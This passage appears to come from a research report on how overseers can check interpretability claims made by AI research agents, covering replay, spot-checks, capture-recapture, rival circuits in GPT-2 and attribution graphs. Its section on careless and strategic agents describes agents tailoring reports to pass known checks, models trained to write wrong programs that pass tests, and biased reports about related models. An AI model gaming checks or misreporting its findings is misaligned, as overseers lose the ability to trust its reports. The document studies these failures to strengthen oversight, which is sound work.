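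In the table, a spot-check means comparing randomly chosen claims with the code and logs. Expert reading means someone who knows the field reads everything but runs nothing new. The letters show the kind of evidence behind each mark: M for a measurement, C for at least one documented case, and R for reasoning about how the check works.

| Error | Replay | Spot-check | Independent rerun | Critic | Expert reading |
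|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented number | Yes (R) | Sometimes (R) | Sometimes (R) | Sometimes (M) | Sometimes (R) |
| Wrong metric | No (C) | Sometimes (R) | Sometimes (C) | Sometimes (C) | Sometimes (C) |
| Selective reporting | No (R) | No (R) | Sometimes (M) | Sometimes (M) | Sometimes (R) |
| Test that misses the claim | No (R) | Sometimes (R) | Sometimes (R) | Sometimes (M) | Sometimes (M) |
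| Missing component | No (R) | No (R) | Sometimes (R) | Sometimes (R) | Sometimes (R) |
| Overbroad wording | No (R) | Sometimes (C) | Sometimes (C) | Sometimes (C) | Sometimes (C) |
| Failure on other inputs | No (R) | No (R) | Sometimes (C) | Sometimes (C) | No (R) |

Only five of the 35 marks are based on measurements, and three of those come from outside interpretability. A model that traced numbers to files caught 64% of the unsupported numbers, repeated runs of an agent reduced false findings to nearly 5%, and a model that could read an agent's logs caught two-thirds of selective reporting cases. The other two are based on how poorly people agreed, with each other and with models, about whether an experiment tests its hypothesis.

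Most of the documented cases come from Bai and colleagues. Their evaluating agent found, for example, validation code that checked whether an item was on a list instead of whether it was valid for the task. The rerun mark for overbroad wording comes from Haklay and colleagues, who tested the "previous-token" label of head 2.6 on general text because their agent's experiments hadn't consistently shown that pattern.

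Even the single "Yes" has an exception, because replay returns the same numbers when the logged code makes up its own data. The row for missing components is based only on reasoning, so nobody knows how often any of the five checks would catch them.

### How many failures did everyone miss?

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them, and seeing what share of a second catch carries a mark. The same method, called capture-recapture, can estimate how many errors two checkers both missed. In the MechEvalAgent study, people found 87 failures and the agent found 118, with 67 in common. The agent therefore found 77% of the failures that people had found. If it also found 77% of all failures, the total is

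87 × 118 ÷ 67 = 153

The two sides recorded 138 different failures between them, and an estimated 15 more were missed by both, or about one for every two projects. The 95% interval for the number missed is roughly 4 to 27, which accounts only for chance.

The method assumes that every recorded failure is real, that a match means the agent and a person found the same flaw, and that the agent was no more likely to find failures a person could also find than failures a person could not. The next table relaxes one assumption at a time.

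| Assumption | Failures missed by both |
|---|---|
| The published counts are right and misses are independent | 15 |
| 20 of the agent's 51 extra failures are false alarms | 9 |
| In 10 of the 67 matches, the two sides found different flaws | 32 |
| The agent's odds of finding a failure are three times as high if people found it | 46 |

False alarms are likely, because an item counted as failed if the agent marked it as failed in any of three runs. Even when both sides failed the same checklist item, they may have found different flaws.

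The last assumption probably matters most. Some failures are obvious to everyone, such as a notebook file that won't open, which both the expert and the agent noticed, while subtle ones are hard for anyone to spot. The expert and the agent therefore miss the same failures more often than they would if their misses were independent, so the true number is higher than 15.

People and the agent also used the same checklist, so neither could record a failure that it didn't cover. Bai and colleagues mention that their agent could find more issues without the checklist. If the projects contained another 40 failures outside the checklist, all three counts would stay the same and the formula would still give 15. The formula also counts a missing package and a wrong account of an attention head as one failure each, so it can't estimate how many mechanism claims were false.

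### Several circuits can fit the same results

Two explanations can both pass a test when only one of them describes how the model works. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested every circuit in a network small enough to allow it, with two hidden layers of three neurons. The network had learned XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits that reproduced the network's output perfectly. Each circuit had, on average, about 536 consistent interpretations as simple logical steps. For instance, a network could compute XOR as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A".

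The median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. It fell when the network learned several tasks at once, up to four. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that language models may behave differently from such small networks.

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found a similar result in GPT-2 on the name task. They ran an automated search twice and penalized the second run for reusing connections from the first. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, and both ranked the right name above the wrong one every time. They shared 96 connections, compared with about 46 for two random circuits of those sizes. Removing either circuit from the model cut accuracy to about 46%, near chance, even though more than 90% of the other circuit was still in place. Each circuit works alone and the model fails without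 it, which is the kind of evidence that usually persuades readers.

Across 20 such searches, only 11 connections appeared in every circuit. Those 11 alone gave over 90% accuracy, and three of them alone gave 86.7%. These three run from the input to the first MLP, then to head 10.7, then to the output. This is surprising, because Wang and colleagues found that head 10.7 normally makes the model less likely to output the correct name.

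The chain may work only because the search sets every other connection to zero. Head 10.7 then receives no information about where to attend, so it presumably spreads its attention evenly. If it lowers a name's score each time it reads that name, it lowers "John" twice and "Mary" once, so "Mary" ends up with the higher score. These three connections can do the task, but the whole model probably doesn't do it that way.

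Chen and colleagues conclude that the model has many different mechanisms for the task, all active at once. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites some independent support from Llama-2 7B, in which several pathways write the answer simultaneously. But the number of rival circuits also depends on how strict the test is, and a stricter test rules out many of them, though evidently not all. When Chen and colleagues made another search method match the model's full set of predictions, instead of only choosing the right name, the least similar pair of circuits shared 34% of their combined connections, up from 6%.

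Reruns are harder to interpret because two careful agents could return different circuits without either making a mistake. Chen and colleagues changed only the order in which a common automated search visited the attention heads in each layer. The resulting circuits averaged 353 connections, and 174 connections appeared in all of them.

Whether this matters depends on what the reader wants the explanation for. Méloux and colleagues point out that someone who only wants to predict or control a model can accept any explanation that lets them do so. That reader can accept a claim to have found "a circuit that does the task", but a reader needs evidence against the rival explanations before accepting a claim to have found "the circuit".

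### What attribution graphs leave out

Instead of a circuit of heads, some reports present an attribution graph, which shows how internal features influenced one another and the output on one prompt. *Circuit Tracing* introduced a version that uses a cross-layer transcoder, a second network trained to imitate the model's MLPs with only a few features active at a time. The graph includes error nodes to add back whatever the transcoder gets wrong. These nodes affect the answer, but nobody can say what they represent.

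Two scores measure how much of the computation the features explain. Completeness is the share of each node's input that doesn't come from error nodes, averaged so that influential nodes count for more. Replacement is the share of the influence on the answer that, when traced all the way back, comes from words in the prompt rather than from error nodes.

*Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) reported a completeness of 0.902 and a replacement score of 0.617 for the language model Qwen3-8B-Base, averaged over 100 prompts. About 38% of the influence on the answer therefore started at error nodes. The replacement score is lower than the completeness because gaps accumulate along a path. If 90% of the input at each step comes from explained sources, a path of five steps avoids error nodes only 59% of the time (0.9^5). Zhuo and colleagues also kept only prompts on which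 the model predicted the right word, so the scores don't cover its mistakes.

A high replacement score is informative only if the graph is small enough to read. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that using every MLP neuron gives a score of 1.0. Even the sparser graphs are large. Zhuo and colleagues' transcoder allows up to 360 active features per token, or 5,400 for a 15-token prompt. Researchers usually prune the less influential features before reading the graph, which leaves out still more of the computation.

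The unexplained part affects the model's behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that when transcoders replace the MLPs without corrections, the model's top prediction matches the original model's on only about 50% of prompts. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports a faithfulness of 0.21 for the interpreted versions of circuits built from similar features. Removing some of the error nodes severely disrupted the model.

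With the error nodes in place, the graph's version of the model matches the original exactly, but *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that the match holds only on the prompt used to build the graph. The method also copies the attention patterns from the original run, so on the name task a graph could show that information came from "Mary" without explaining why a head attended to "Mary" instead of "John", and neither score measures that gap.

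### Inputs that nobody tried

Testing more prompts of one kind gives little evidence about other kinds. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) split single tasks into variants, used 600 prompts to find a circuit for each variant, and tested the circuits on 200 new prompts per variant. Circuits often failed on another variant of the same task. In all three models tested, some pairs of variants of the name task had circuits that each failed to explain the model's behaviour on the other variant's prompts. An agent could therefore hold back 200 prompts, pass a fair test on them, and still be wrong about the task as a whole.

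The named components may also do much more than the task in question. A claim that certain heads matter for addition can be true even if those heads matter for almost everything. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of whole components overlap even between unrelated tasks, such as addition and the ARC benchmark, whereas circuits made of individual neurons were specific to their tasks.

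### Careless and strategic agents

A careless agent's mistakes don depend on how they will be checked, so a check that caught 80% of its errors last month will probably catch about 80% this month. A strategic agent shapes its report to pass the checks it expects. Training that rewards passing a known test can produce this behavior even if the agent doesn't intend to deceive anyone. For example, Wen and colleagues' models learned to write incorrect programs that passed the simple tests people usually ran.

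A fall in failed checks doesn't tell a team whether the agent has become more careful or has learned what the checks look for. Suppose each report contains ten false claims and the checks catch eight. If the agent becomes more careful, both the caught and the missed kinds of error should become rarer. If it learns what the checks look for, the eight disappear and the other two remain or multiply. The team sees the same fall in failures in both cases. Capture-recapture doesn't help, because errors that every checker misses never enter the counts.

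The best checks against a strategic agent are those it can't predict, such as a random sample drawn after the report is final. But a random sample doesn't help with a false claim that looks true on inspection. To catch one, the reader needs prompts the agent hasn't seen, or an experiment devised after the report arrived. Such an experiment takes expert time, and it becomes less useful once agents learn to expect it. Replay is much weaker against a strategic agent, because it reruns code the agent wrote.

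This distinction matters more when an agent studies a model of its own family, from the same developer and with similar training. An agent has no obvious stake in what head 9.9 of GPT-2 small does, but a report that a closely related model has no mechanism for behaving differently when observed could affect whether people release, restrict or retrain that model. If training has given the agent any preference about the outcome, its errors may lean in one direction. Such errors don't cancel out over many reports, and a critic from the same family may share them.

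An agent with no such preference could still share blind spots with the model it studies. If both learned the same odd association in training, the agent may treat the resulting behaviour as normal and never test it. Similarity might also help the agent guess what the other model does, but a good guess isn't evidence about a mechanism. These arguments are general, and the size of either effect is unknown. Sensible precautions are to have people choose the prompts and to use a critic from another developer, although models from different companies still share many errors.

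### What an overseer may sign

Suppose an agent writes a report of 120 claims, concluding that GPT-2 small uses the three-connection chain through head 10.7 to find the recipient in the name task. A reader replays the code and gets 86.7% again, then checks 26 randomly drawn claims and finds no errors. If the reader would recognize every false claim in the sample, this gives 95% confidence that fewer than 12 of the 120 are false. For a reader who recognizes only 64% of false claims, the limit is about 20.

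The overseer, who is responsible for any decision based on the report, may sign this sentence:

"We reran the logged code on the same prompts and got the reported numbers, including 86.7% accuracy with all other connections set to zero. We also checked a random sample of 26 of the 120 claims and found no errors."

They may not sign this one:

"We have verified that GPT-2 small finds the recipient through head 10.7."

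| Words in the second sentence | What the checks left open | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| "We have verified" | The sample had only a 22% chance of including the main conclusion | Check every key claim |
| "GPT-2 small finds" | The experiment switched off the rest of the model | Patch head 10.7 in the intact model |
| "the recipient" | The prompts came from a few sentence templates | Try other kinds of sentence |
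| "through head 10.7" | Other circuits do the task at least as well | Find prompts on which the rival circuits predict different answers |

Wang and colleagues' results suggest that patching head 10.7 in the intact model would raise the lead for the right name, whereas the agent's conclusion implies that patching would lower it.
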